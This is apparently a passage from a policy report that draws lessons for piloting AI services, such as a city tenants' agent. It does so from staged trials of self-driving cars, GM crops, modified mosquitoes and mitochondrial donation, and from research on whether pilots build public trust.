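Britain also began with trials. In 2014 the government held a competition and funded three projects, in Greenwich, in Bristol, and in Milton Keynes and Coventry. In 2015 it published a code of practice for testing. A person stayed ready to take control, and existing law allowed the trials, so Parliament did not have to decide who would be responsible when nobody was driving.

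In 2018 the UK government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that recommend changes to the law, to review the rules for automated vehicles. They consulted the public three times and published 75 recommendations in January 2022. The Automated Vehicles Act followed in May 2024.

The Act's main ideas come from that review. The commissions recommended that a company should be responsible for how an authorised car drives itself, and that the person in the driving seat should be immune from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is in control. They also recommended a separate licensing system for operators of cars with no responsible person inside, and a ban on advertising that makes driver assistance sound like self-driving. The Act includes all of these measures. Such specific matches, and the fact that the review came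 first, justify "content changed" for the review, and quite possibly "existence or timing changed".

The trials had a less direct effect. In the Bristol project, the insurer AXA and a law firm studied who should pay after a crash. A 2018 law then made insurers compensate victims first and recover the money from the manufacturer later. The trial may have helped insurers accept this arrangement, but the government had already consulted on insurance in 2016, so the timing doesn't show whether it did. The trials may also have given companies and officials practical experience to draw on when the commissions consulted them. The evidence for both effects is less clear than the match between the review and the Act.

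Britain has since reversed the usual order by passing the main law first and then running larger pilots. In June 2025 the government brought forward the start of small commercial pilots to spring 2026. These pilots cover taxi-like and bus-like services with no safety driver. The government expected the rest of the Act to take effect in the second half of 2027. Operators need a permit, and for taxi-like services the local licensing authority must agree. When deciding on a permit, officials must consider whether the service will improve understanding of how to design such services for older and disabled passengers. The permit must require the operator to publish reports on how it has met those passengers' needs.

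Under this arrangement, the findings can inform the detailed regulations that ministers still have to write under the Act. The FAA, by contrast, ran its pilots before it had a draft to test. But British pilots that begin in 2026 would have little more than a year to affect regulations due in 2027, and officials would have to draft much of the text before they saw a full year of results.

### Why failures had more influence than flight data

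The Cruise collision was a single event with a victim and a video, and the DMV already had the power to act on it. The FAA received monthly flight reports from different programmes and had to combine and interpret them before they could support any change. It did not set aside staff time for this until auditors told it to. A serious failure also gives officials a reason to act that they can easily explain to the public.

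When rules are based on failures, someone has to be hurt first, or nearly hurt, and a rule written after one dramatic case may neglect more common and less visible problems. San Francisco partly avoided these drawbacks because its fire department recorded minor incidents, and those records also led to new duties. The department could keep these records because it was independent of the companies and its own crews had to deal with the stopped cars.

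AI systems will often fail less visibly than driverless cars. If the tenants' agent gives someone the wrong deadline, the tenant may never learn why they lost their case. A regulator that waits for an AI equivalent of the Cruise collision could wait a long time while smaller harms accumulate. Advice agencies and courts could report such cases, as the fire department did for driverless cars, if they were asked to record them and had a regulator to send them to.

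The British review is easier to copy. Lawyers can work out who should be responsible for an agent's mistakes before anyone runs a large pilot, as the Law Commissions did for cars. But cars have one main task, and the commissions could assign responsibility for driving to one company. With a general-purpose assistant, the model's developer, the supplier that adapted it and the city that set its permissions may all contribute to the same error.

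## What happened after staged trials of genetically modified organisms?

Some trials of genetically modified (GM) organisms come closer to the full proposal than any drone or self-driving car programme, because they combined limited field use with ethical scrutiny and organised public engagement. Their outcomes differed widely. A British crop trial largely determined which crops the government would accept, while a national debate in the same year had little visible effect on that choice. In Burkina Faso, the government closed a mosquito project six weeks after its own agency approved a release.

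### The Farm Scale Evaluations

By the end of the 1990s, several GM crops had cleared most of the regulatory hurdles to commercial growing in Britain. They tolerated a herbicide that kills almost every other plant, so a farmer could spray a whole field and leave only the crop. Firbank, Heard and colleagues (2003), in *An introduction to the Farm‐Scale Evaluations of genetically modified herbicide‐tolerant crops*, describe a remaining concern that better weed control could mean less wildlife, because weeds support farmland birds and other species. The industry agreed to delay commercial planting until the government had tested this.

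The trial tested whether growing GM herbicide-tolerant crops under normal farming conditions changed the amount of wildlife in and around the fields. Researchers sowed half of each field with the GM variety and the other half with a conventional one. Both halves had the same farmer and weather, so differences between farms could not distort the comparison. *Design of the farm-scale evaluations of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* (Rothery, Clark and Perry, 2003) describes an experiment that covered four crops over three years and recorded a wide range of weeds and invertebrates.

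Squire recalls in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops* that the scientists first reanalysed older data and concluded that they needed 60 to 75 sites to detect an effect above the natural variation in farmland. *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*, a later study that reused the trial data, reports 266 fields, which the organisers chose to represent the range of British arable farming. *Dedicated biomass crops can enhance biodiversity in the arable landscape*, which drew on 255 fields, reports that the effects on wildlife did not vary with the year or the location. Site selection bias was therefore a much smaller problem than in China's policy experiments.

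| Crop | Fields | Wildlife in the GM half | Government's decision in March 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | 66 | Less | Oppose commercial growing under the tested management |
| Spring oilseed rape | 67 | Less | Oppose commercial growing under the tested management |
| Maize | 68 | More | Accept in principle, with conditions |
| Winter oilseed rape | 65 | Fewer broad-leaved weeds, bees and butterflies (published in 2005) | Results not yet available |

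Times Higher Education complained in *Largest ever GM crop trials deliver inconclusive results* (2003) that the first results, published that October, did not show whether GM technology was better or worse for the environment. The researchers had not designed the trial to answer that question. Walgate pointed out in *Mixed results in GM crop trial* that the studies were less about GM crops directly than about comparing two ways of controlling weeds. A GM crop that tolerated no herbicide might have had none of the effects they found.

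The maize result depended heavily on what the GM crop was compared with. Most conventional maize growers in the trial used atrazine, a powerful and long-lasting weedkiller, so the GM half did well against an unusually harsh alternative. The European Union decided to withdraw atrazine just as the results came out. The trial's scientists reanalysed their data and concluded that the advantage of GM maize would probably shrink but not disappear. An AI pilot could face the same problem if the office procedure it was compared with changed before the report came out.

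### GM Nation?

While the scientists were analysing their data, the government held a public debate on whether Britain should grow GM crops. An advisory body, the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, had suggested the debate (*Between Policy and Politics*). Its stated aim was to give the government information about the public's views, "particularly at the grass roots level" (Gaskell 2004, *Science policy and society*). In June and July 2003 the organisers held six regional meetings, and local groups held several hundred more. Anyone could attend or fill in a questionnaire, on paper or online.

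The organisers also recruited 77 people who had not been active on the issue. These "narrow but deep" groups met twice, two weeks apart, and gathered information in between. The final report said that people were generally uneasy about GM crops, had little wish to see them grown soon, and distrusted both the government and the companies. As the recruited groups learned more, they became more worried about several risks but also more willing to accept some benefits.

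Critics questioned whether the participants were representative. More than 36,000 people returned questionnaires, and Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) investigated how far these respondents were self-selected in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*. About 86% of respondents were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food. The debate's evaluators commissioned a survey of a representative sample of 1,363 people, who were interviewed at home shortly afterwards (Ipsos' *GM Food*). In that survey, 36% opposed GM food, according to FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004). The two questions were worded differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 50-point gap.

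The organisers presented the recruited groups as a check on the open meetings. According to the Open University, the organisers first used these groups to argue that the general public was not "a completely different audience" from the activists. After two critics challenged this, the organisers played down the claim and stressed instead that the groups showed how people's views developed. That is a better use of the groups, because even a perfectly random sample of 77 people would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

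The debate therefore made opposition look stronger than it was, but opponents still clearly outnumbered supporters in the representative survey. Many respondents took neither side, and 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate GM food.

### What the trial changed and what the debate changed

Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, announced the government's decisions on 9 March 2004, which followed the trial's results for each crop. Britain would oppose growing GM beet and oilseed rape anywhere in the EU under the management tested in the trial. Farmers could grow GM maize only as they had in the trial or in another way that did not harm the environment. The companies would also have to study how herbicide use on conventional maize changed after atrazine was withdrawn, and submit new evidence if they wanted to renew the existing EU consent, which expired in October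 2006.

On the four-step scale, the refusals count as "existence or timing changed" and the conditions on maize as "content changed". The dates fit, the government explained the link in its announcement, and the condition about atrazine would not have come from any other source. This is much clearer evidence of influence than the American drone pilots provide. The government had arranged the trial to answer a question it already had to decide, and the industry was waiting for the answer.

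The debate had no comparable effect on the choice of crops. Participants showed little support for growing GM crops commercially in the near future, but the government accepted maize and said there was no scientific case for a blanket ban. The rest of the announcement reflected their concerns more clearly. Ministers promised rules to keep GM and other crops apart, consultation on compensation for farmers who lost money through contamination, and guidance for farmers who wanted voluntary GM-free zones. The GM sector, not taxpayers, would fund the compensation. The debate may have strengthened these promises, but advisers and EU officials were already working on the separation of crops, so "findings cited" is the safer verdict.

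Three weeks later, Bayer CropScience, the company behind the maize, dropped its plans to sell the variety in Britain. It said the conditions would cause another open-ended delay and make the five-year-old variety uneconomic. The consent had only two and a half years left, and British supermarkets had been avoiding GM ingredients since 1999. Bayer might have waited if it had expected strong demand, so the market probably influenced its decision too. Through the market, public opinion may have had more influence on what farmers planted than on what the government allowed.

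The government had approved a crop together with a way of managing it. A regulator could likewise allow a housing assistant only with the level of human checking used in the pilot. The supplier might then decide that the product was no longer worth selling, as Bayer's withdrawal illustrates.

### The WHO's phased pathway for mosquitoes

Researchers want to genetically modify the mosquitoes that spread malaria and dengue, either to reduce their numbers or to stop them from carrying the diseases. The World Health Organization recommends testing the modified mosquitoes in four phases, set out in its *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (second edition, 2021).

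| Phase | Where researchers test the mosquitoes | What they try to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratories and indoor cages | Does the modification work, and are there early signs of harm? |
| 2 | Large outdoor cages, or small releases at isolated sites | Do the mosquitoes behave as expected in more natural conditions? |
| 3 | A series of open releases | Do infections or illness among people fall? |
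| 4 | Routine use in disease control | Do the mosquitoes remain safe and effective? |

Before each new phase, developers should meet criteria for safety and effectiveness, obtain regulatory and ethical approval, and show that the project is socially acceptable. The WHO wants "go" and "no-go" criteria for moving to the next stage of testing, and an independent board to monitor trials that measure disease. Researchers may also have to repeat a phase, as GeneConvene's *What is the WHO recommended phased testing pathway for genetically modified mosquitoes?* explains. This design for a staged pilot is more complete than any of the AI schemes.

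The WHO also says researchers have different duties to different groups. People who give blood samples or personal data must normally give individual consent. A mosquito release affects everyone nearby, so the community should take part in deciding whether it goes ahead. Researchers need not seek out people elsewhere, but should answer their concerns respectfully.

The pathway is harder to apply to a *gene drive*, which some researchers hope eventually to use. A gene drive makes a gene pass to far more than the usual half of an insect's offspring, so the gene spreads through the wild population. A few escaped mosquitoes could start that spread. The WHO accepts that separate phases may be impossible for such insects after the laboratory phase, and describes a sequence of expanding releases instead. Researchers might not be able to recall a gene drive, much as OpenAI could not withdraw a published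 version of GPT-2.

The guidance is also voluntary. *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive* notes that national authorities would decide on any trial under their own laws. All seven people who wrote the 2021 edition declared a professional interest in modified mosquitoes. They bring expertise, but their interest gives critics a reason to want others to help set the tests.

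### Consent and release in Bana

Target Malaria, a research consortium funded mainly by American foundations, followed much of this pathway in Burkina Faso. It planned to test sterile males first, then males that father almost only sons, and finally a gene drive. Male mosquitoes do not bite, so neither of the first two strains could transmit malaria.

The first release was to take place in Bana, a village of about 130 family compounds. *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021), written by people who worked on the project, describes years of preparation. The researchers studied how the village made decisions, held 35 interviews and 15 group discussions, and worked out a shared vocabulary for ideas that had no word in the local language. They used pictures and a play to explain the plan. Villagers helped choose their representatives,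 and a public meeting confirmed the list. Four representatives, including the chief, signed the agreement in 2018.

In 2017 Target Malaria audited this work against 49 criteria, using two members of its own staff and an outside expert. The auditors found good understanding in Bana, but less in the region, the country and Souroukoudingan, a second village. They also found gaps in the project's analysis of how power at different levels of society could affect decisions. The team formally asked for the village's agreement only after a follow-up check found improvement.

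In a survey in early 2019, 96% of those interviewed in Bana agreed with the research, but only a little over half could describe how the release would work. The project's own staff conducted the interviews, usually with the head of each household, who may have found it awkward to object. Pare Toe and colleagues say that women, young people and minorities expressed similar views. Moloo (2018), writing before the release, doubted that the villages had given anything close to "free, prior, and informed consent".

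No agreed standard existed for settling this dispute. *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* reports that researchers often have no specific guidance on how a community should decide or who should speak for it. Pare Toe and colleagues acknowledge that an internal audit cannot replace outside oversight. They also acknowledge that the findings of the ethics committee and the public consultation were not published before the release.

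On 1 July 2019, researchers in Burkina Faso released about 6,400 sterile GM male mosquitoes and 8,500 of their unmodified brothers, all marked with coloured dust. *Mark-release-recapture experiment in Burkina Faso demonstrates reduced fitness and dispersal* (Yao, Millogo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team recaptured 527 of the marked mosquitoes over 20 days. The GM males lived for an estimated 2.6 to 3.9 days on average, about half as long as their brothers, and the team caught no GM males after day 11. Over the next seven months, the researchers tested about 1,090 mosquitoes and found the modification in none.

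By the rule of three, that result puts the share of mosquitoes carrying the modification below about 0.3%, and sterile males could not have passed it on anyway. The team learned from the release how modified males survive and move, but almost nothing about how a gene drive would spread. Staged trials in any field can have this weakness, because organisers often make the first stage safe by leaving out the property that worries people most.

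### The halt in August 2025

For the next step, Target Malaria obtained a biosafety permit on 11 July 2025 and an environmental permit four days later. The national health ethics committee approved the plan, and the villages agreed. On 11 August the team released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in Souroukoudingan. They were genetically modified to father mostly sons but carried no gene drive, so the modification should have faded from the population over several generations.

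A week later, police searched the research institute and sealed its laboratories. In *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*, Kupferschmidt (2025) reports that officers searched staff members' pockets for mosquitoes. On 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended the project. Scientists killed the remaining insects, and the government sprayed the village with insecticide. According to Target Malaria (2025), the agency that had granted the biosafety permit was under the same ministry's technical supervision.

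UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* (2026) summarises the government's reasons as biosafety risks, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. There were other pressures too. A coalition of Burkinabè campaigners had called for precaution (allAfrica, *Le gouvernement met fin au projet expérimental de lutte contre le paludisme*, 2025). The Spokesman-Review reports that pro-Russian influencers had spread false claims that the project was causing dengue, which different mosquitoes carry. The army had taken power in 2022, and AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) describes the project as the latest non-governmental organisation to come under pressure from the military rulers.

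Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these factors contributed. The trial's results can hardly have been the cause, because the mosquitoes had been released only a week earlier. The government was reacting to the release itself and to what the project had come to represent.

The halt shows that local consent cannot replace national political support. It does not show that community engagement was useless, because the villages agreed to both releases and the national government made the decision to stop. The 2017 audit had found weaker understanding at national level, although the project had kept in regular contact with ministries, members of parliament and its critics. A broader national debate might have helped, but a military government could have ignored that too.

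The halt in Burkina Faso also harmed research elsewhere. Mark Benedict, a mosquito geneticist who used to work for Target Malaria, said that sites for field tests had become much harder to find (remarks reproduced by jmason.ie, 2025). Nakkazi (2025) reports in *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa’s malaria research* that the halt disrupted plans in Uganda, where scientists are studying the same type of mosquito in containment. Target Malaria still hopes to test a gene drive in an African country by 2030. In May 2026, about 50 experts from 15 African countries met in Accra to discuss how to regulate such work.

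### Oxitec in the Florida Keys

The British company Oxitec faced opposition much earlier, which changed the location of its trial but did not stop it. Oxitec wanted to release modified males of *Aedes aegypti*, the main carrier of dengue, in the Florida Keys. In 2012 the Key West city commission objected. Four years later, residents of Key Haven, the proposed site, voted against the release in a non-binding referendum, while voters in the surrounding county supported it. After the referendum, the local mosquito control district approved a trial elsewhere in the Keys, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

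Responsibility for regulating the mosquitoes moved from the Food and Drug Administration to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2017. Oxitec had not yet released any mosquitoes in the Keys, so the trial's findings cannot have been the reason for the change. Oxitec applied again with a second version, whose female offspring die before they can bite. In May 2020, the EPA granted a two-year permit that it could cancel at any time. The state and the mosquito district also approved, and releases began in 2021.

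The EPA reviewed the available data and public comments before it expanded and extended the testing in March 2022 (EPA, 2022). The trial could not expand without this review. The releases ended in November 2023 after three seasons. Oxitec and the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District said the males had performed well and could reduce the local *Aedes aegypti* population (FKMCD-Oxitec Mosquito Project, 2023).

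Both organisations had an interest in that conclusion. Reducing the number of mosquitoes also does not necessarily reduce disease, and an effect on disease would probably be difficult to demonstrate (Smithsonian Magazine's *First US Open-Air Test of Genetically Modified Mosquitoes Deemed a Success*). The trial therefore left open whether the mosquitoes reduce disease, a question the WHO reserves for its third phase. Routine use would need a separate commercial approval from the EPA, and the trial data could contribute to it (FKMCD-Oxitec Mosquito Project's *FKMCD Oxitec Mosquito Project Fact Sheet*). Brazil's biosafety authority had already given the same mosquito full approval in May 2020, the month the EPA first allowed an American test.

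Florida's trial was easier to defend than Burkina Faso's because an elected local board had made the final decision, the public agency that already controlled mosquitoes was a partner, and opponents had won a change of site. US courts and agencies also constrain sudden political decisions, so the early vote does not fully explain the difference.

### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Britain handled mitochondrial donation differently. This fertility treatment is for women who risk passing on a serious inherited disease. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA, which children inherit from their mother. In the version used at a clinic in Newcastle, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA from a fertilised egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. About 99.9% of the child's DNA comes from the parents (Genomics Education Programme).

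The law did not allow doctors to use such embryos in treatment, so nobody could run a pilot with patients first. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the fertility regulator, organised several expert safety reviews from 2011. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body, examined the ethics in 2012. That year the HFEA also ran a public dialogue that combined workshops, a representative survey, open meetings and a questionnaire. As in GM Nation?, people who chose to fill in the questionnaire were more hostile than those the organisers had recruited, but this time the organisers had planned several methods so that they could compare the results.

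The government consulted on draft regulations in 2014, and both houses of Parliament approved them in February 2015. The HFEA waited for another scientific review before it allowed clinics to apply in December 2016, and licensed the Newcastle clinic in 2017. An HFEA committee still has to approve every patient. By July 2025 it had approved 35, according to HFEA (2025).

*Mitochondrial Donation in a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results that month. Twenty-two women had started or completed the treatment, and eight children had been born, all healthy at birth. None showed signs of mitochondrial disease (Newcastle Hospitals), although three had some health issues. With no cases among eight children, an exact calculation gives an upper bound of about 31% on the risk of disease, even before accounting for the pair of identical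 twins among them. The results are encouraging, but only longer follow-up of more children can establish how safe the treatment is.

Parliament decided that the treatment was acceptable in principle without waiting for such evidence. It left the regulator to control how quickly experience accumulated, by approving or refusing each patient's application.

### The order of trial, debate and law

| Case | Order of events |
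|---|---|
| British GM crops | Existing approval law; public debate; trial results; decision on each crop |
| Target Malaria | Existing biosafety law; village agreement; permits; release; national halt |
| Oxitec in Florida | Local vote; federal, state and district approval; releases; separate approval needed for routine use |
| Mitochondrial donation | Expert reviews and public dialogue; vote in Parliament; licensed treatment; published results |

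The British crop debate ended in July 2003, three months before the trial results appeared. Participants could say whether they liked the idea of GM crops, but not whether they would accept fewer weeds in beet fields as a result. If the government had held the meetings after October, people could have discussed the choice that ministers faced. An early debate is still useful for choosing what a trial should measure, as the public groups in the SPICE project suggested, but by 2003 the crop researchers had already settled their research question.

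In the mitochondrial case, by contrast, the public was consulted about the law before it was passed, so the dialogue could still affect whether Parliament permitted the treatment and on what terms. After the vote, the clinic did not have to defend its authority to treat each new patient, and the permission remained in force through several changes of government. In Burkina Faso, the project had permits from officials, but there was no comparable national decision about the technology.

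Four cases are too few to show that the order of events caused these outcomes. Mitochondrial donation helps a small number of families who ask for it, and an experienced specialist regulator oversees it. GM crops and mosquitoes affect people who never agreed to take part. An AI housing agent would too, so it would probably provoke disputes more like those over crops and mosquitoes.

Parliament could also legislate before the first patient was treated because it knew which procedure it was permitting. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, so lawmakers who wanted to act before a pilot would have to authorise particular uses, such as drafting letters to tenants, and require a new decision before anyone added another.

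## Do pilots make the public trust a technology more?

The villages that hosted Burkina Faso's mosquito trials agreed to them, but campaigners elsewhere in the country urged caution. Anyone who says a pilot "builds public trust" therefore needs to specify who trusts what.

A person may trust a technology, the organisation that runs it or the regulator that supervises it, and one event can affect each differently. When Cruise admitted filing a false report about its 2023 collision, San Franciscans had a reason to trust Cruise less, but not necessarily to trust another company's cars less. The state's suspension of Cruise may even have raised some people's trust in the regulator. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which uses a 2023 survey of American adults, treats trust in AI systems, in the industry and in AI governance separately.

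Trust is also different from trustworthiness, which is whether something deserves trust. If a pilot shows that the tenants' agent gets one deadline in fifty wrong, tenants who relied on it for eviction notices should trust it less, and a pilot that made them trust it more would have misled them. The useful test is therefore whether trust moves towards the level the evidence supports, not simply whether it rises.

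### Before and after a ride

Most of the direct evidence comes from self-driving vehicles, because researchers can question people just before and just after their first ride. Shi, Wang and colleagues gave rides to people at an industry conference in Florida (*The effect of ride experience on changing opinions toward autonomous vehicle safety*, 2021). Mason, Carney and Gaspar drove older people around eastern Iowa (*Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America*, 2022). Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues let German drivers try a Mercedes that drives itself in slow motorway traffic but can prompt the driver to take over (*Acceptance and Trust*, 2023).

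| Study | Participants | Ride | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 166 conference visitors | Two trips on a 200-metre route | The number who agreed that self-driving vehicles are safe rose from 72 (43%) to 131 (79%) |
| Mason and colleagues | 85 older adults | 90 minutes on highways, gravel roads and town streets | Trust rose and suspicion fell; intention to use such vehicles did not clearly change |
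| Schwindt-Drews and colleagues | 30 drivers new to this level of automation | At least one 17-kilometre circuit, partly under automation | Trust rose from 4.8 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale; perceived safety did not clearly change |

The German increase is more than one standard deviation, which is large for an attitude. Smaller or less detailed reports also found improvements. Feys, Rombaut and Vanhaverbeke (2021) found that a test ride improved the attitudes of 27 people, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *What drives people to accept automated vehicles?*, found that riding increased trust. But *Impacts of Riding Comfort on the Attitudes of Riders, Drivers, and Pedestrians* (2023), which surveyed people before and after they rode a public shuttle in Dunedin, Florida, concluded that an unsatisfactory trip could make attitudes worse.

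None of the three studies in the table had a comparison group that answered the questions twice without riding. Some participants may have given more positive answers the second time because they could guess what the researchers hoped to hear. All three teams also took their final measurement on the day of the ride, so nobody knows whether the increase lasted a month.

It is also unclear what the riders had come to trust. The Iowa shuttle carried a safety driver, a co-pilot and a researcher, and Mason and colleagues think the safety driver probably influenced people's impressions. Riders underestimated how much of the trip the computer had driven. *Predicting Autonomous Shuttle Acceptance in Older Drivers* describes another trial, held in a deserted bus depot, in which the safety operator explained the shuttle's capabilities during the ride. A friendly expert's explanation could by itself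 improve someone's opinion of the shuttle.

The German results show how people can come to trust a technology more than the evidence justifies. On average, each driver used the automated system for about 15 minutes, at no more than 60 kilometres an hour. Drivers can learn from such a short trip whether the car brakes smoothly, but almost nothing about how often it crashes. Yet afterwards they rated their own eyes as less important for controlling the car (5.2 out of 7, down from 6.2), although they had to be ready to take over. Schwindt-Drews and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had not experienced a system's limits quickly overestimated it and became careless.

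### Riders were different before they rode

People who volunteer to try a new technology tend to like it already. Mason and colleagues found their 85 riders by emailing 701 older people on the register of a driving-simulator centre and putting up flyers along the route. More than four in five of the riders had a degree. The researchers acknowledge that they probably attracted people with a particular interest in automated driving and missed reluctant people. The Florida conference visitors had come to an event about automated vehicles, and even before the ride, none of them strongly disagreed that the vehicles were safe.

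The same pattern appears among paying customers. USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents conducted between February and May 2026. Only 5% had used a driverless taxi in the past year, and users were more likely to be under 40 and to have a degree.

This makes it misleading to compare users with everyone else. Suppose 200 of the city's 3,000 tenants volunteer to try the agent, and 70% of the volunteers already trust AI, compared with 40% of the other tenants. A survey afterwards would show a 30-percentage-point gap even if the agent had changed nobody's mind. Surveys taken only after a ride have this problem. Zoellick, Kuhlmey and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing acceptance of electric automated vehicles after exposure*, found high acceptance among 125 people who had ridden a vehicle around a Berlin hospital site, but we can't tell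 from such a result how much of the acceptance came from the ride and how much from the riders' earlier enthusiasm.

Questioning the same riders before and after solves that problem for them, but it doesn't show how a sceptic would have reacted, and it leaves out people who encounter the technology without choosing to. Bedekar (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed more than 1,200 pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, where companies test self-driving cars, and highlighted gaps in the city's infrastructure and differences between groups of residents. Passengers who enjoyed their trip would have had little reason to mention infrastructure problems such as a missing cycle lane.

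### Cities with driverless taxis

The best evidence about a wider public comes from San Francisco. *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), published by the local advocacy group GrowSF, asked voters whether they supported letting driverless vehicles carry passengers in the city.

| | September 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 44% | 67% |
| Oppose | 51% | 29% |
| Strongly oppose | 35% | 16% |

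A 3.5-point margin of error cannot explain a 23-point change, and the question was about the city's actual streets. GrowSF attributes the change to familiarity and Waymo's safety record. Both explanations are plausible, and "safer than human driving" was the most common reason supporters gave, at 30%. But the pollsters asked only supporters for their reasons. They also did not follow the same voters over time, so the polls cannot show that individual critics changed their minds.

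The operators had also changed. In September 2023 both Cruise and Waymo were running driverless taxis in San Francisco. By July 2025 Cruise's owner had stopped funding its robotaxi business, so some of the increase may reflect trust in Waymo rather than in driverless cars. Most of the increase also came after the state had allowed full commercial service. The increase is therefore evidence about two years of everyday use, which a six-month pilot with 200 people would not reproduce.

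Opinion was still favourable in 2026, though less one-sided than the GrowSF figures suggest. In a poll of 1,077 registered voters, reported by the San Francisco Chronicle and republished by Mass Transit, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. The earlier question offered no "mixed" answer, so the drop from 67% to 42% does not mean support fell.

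Los Angeles has driverless taxis as well, but USC Schaeffer found that only 9% of the county's residents considered them safe from accidents, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. More residents considered them safe from crime and harassment (23%) than said the same of taxis with a driver (17%). Nationally, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) found that 61% of American adults were not very or not at all enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars, and Marist Poll's *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025* (2025) found that 56% were unlikely to try a driverless taxi. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but success in one city has clearly not persuaded the country as a whole.

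### What a crash does to opinion

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Shi and colleagues write that this and other fatal crashes damaged people's opinion of the technology's safety, but they give no figures for how large the fall was or how long it lasted.

The San Francisco polls also cannot show how support changed immediately after the Cruise collision. GrowSF ran its first poll in September 2023, and the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian on 2 October. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) attributes some of the city's earlier scepticism to incidents involving Cruise, but only those before the collision, such as stopped cars blocking fire engines, could have influenced the September figures. Support may have fallen sharply that autumn and then recovered, or it may not have fallen at all. The polls do show that a serious injury and a false report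 did not prevent majority support less than two years later, after the regulator had acted and another company had continued operating.

Failures can also affect people's views of unrelated systems. The OECD reviewed a set of government uses of AI and identified public resistance as a potential challenge in almost half of them. It traced some of the concern to earlier, well-known failures of automated decisions. A city running a careful pilot may start with less trust because of another government's mistake.

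### Using AI and being managed by it

Two randomised experiments from 2023 tested whether contact with AI changes people's political views about it. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 British adults with ChatGPT accounts and gave them three short tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute at work. They encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Afterwards, the users were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. They gave their answers in the same session, which lasted about half an hour, so the effect may have faded by the next day.

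King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes the other experiment, in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv hired more than 1,500 online workers. Either a human manager or an algorithm assigned each worker's task. Working for the algorithm affected workers' job satisfaction and performance but did not change their views on whether governments should use AI in areas such as policing and welfare. This was true whether the algorithm had treated them well or badly.

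Haslberger and colleagues' participants used AI as a tool and answered general questions right away, whereas Margalit and Raviv's workers were subject to its decisions and answered questions about government days later. Either difference could explain the contrasting results. If the reason is whether people used the AI or were subject to it, tenants who use the city's agent might become less keen on regulation, while landlords who only receive its letters would not.

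Outside experiments, the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that familiarity and trust often go together, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found that acceptance fell between two waves of a survey as chatbots spread, which suggests that use does not reliably produce acceptance. Using AI does not necessarily make people better judges of it, either. In a survey of 5,154 American adults described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, compared with 59% of all adults, but daily users scored 49% on a test of 12 statements and the whole sample scored 48%.

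### Approving of oversight and responding to it

Large majorities say they want AI to be supervised. In polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, 89% of the public supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers, according to TechRound. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, of the research organisation RAND, found very strong support for monitoring AI among 2,000 American adults. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between hypothetical regulations. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals that put safety first than those that put innovation first. The preference for government over private control was about a quarter as large, and Brazilians slightly preferred private control.

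These answers show what people want from a regulator, but they are little evidence of whether having one would make people trust AI more. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who considered AI risky were more likely to support regulation, while trust in government made no significant difference. High support for oversight may therefore reflect worry about AI.

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) comes closer to measuring the effect of safeguards. The researchers showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which one they would rather have assess them. They varied each feature of the systems at random, so they could estimate how much it raised a system's chance of being chosen.

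| Feature | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after suggestions from the AI | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides among those who pass the AI's screening | 25.7 |
| A rejected applicant can ask a human to look again | 15.6 |
| An applicant can choose a human assessment from the start | 12.9 |
| The system explains its decision | 12.8 |
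| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Independent oversight increased acceptance, but much less than a right that applicants could use themselves. This suggests that an easy way to reach a housing officer would increase acceptance of the tenants' agent more than an ethics panel that tenants never meet. The city might still need the panel, because an appeal helps only those who notice that something has gone wrong.

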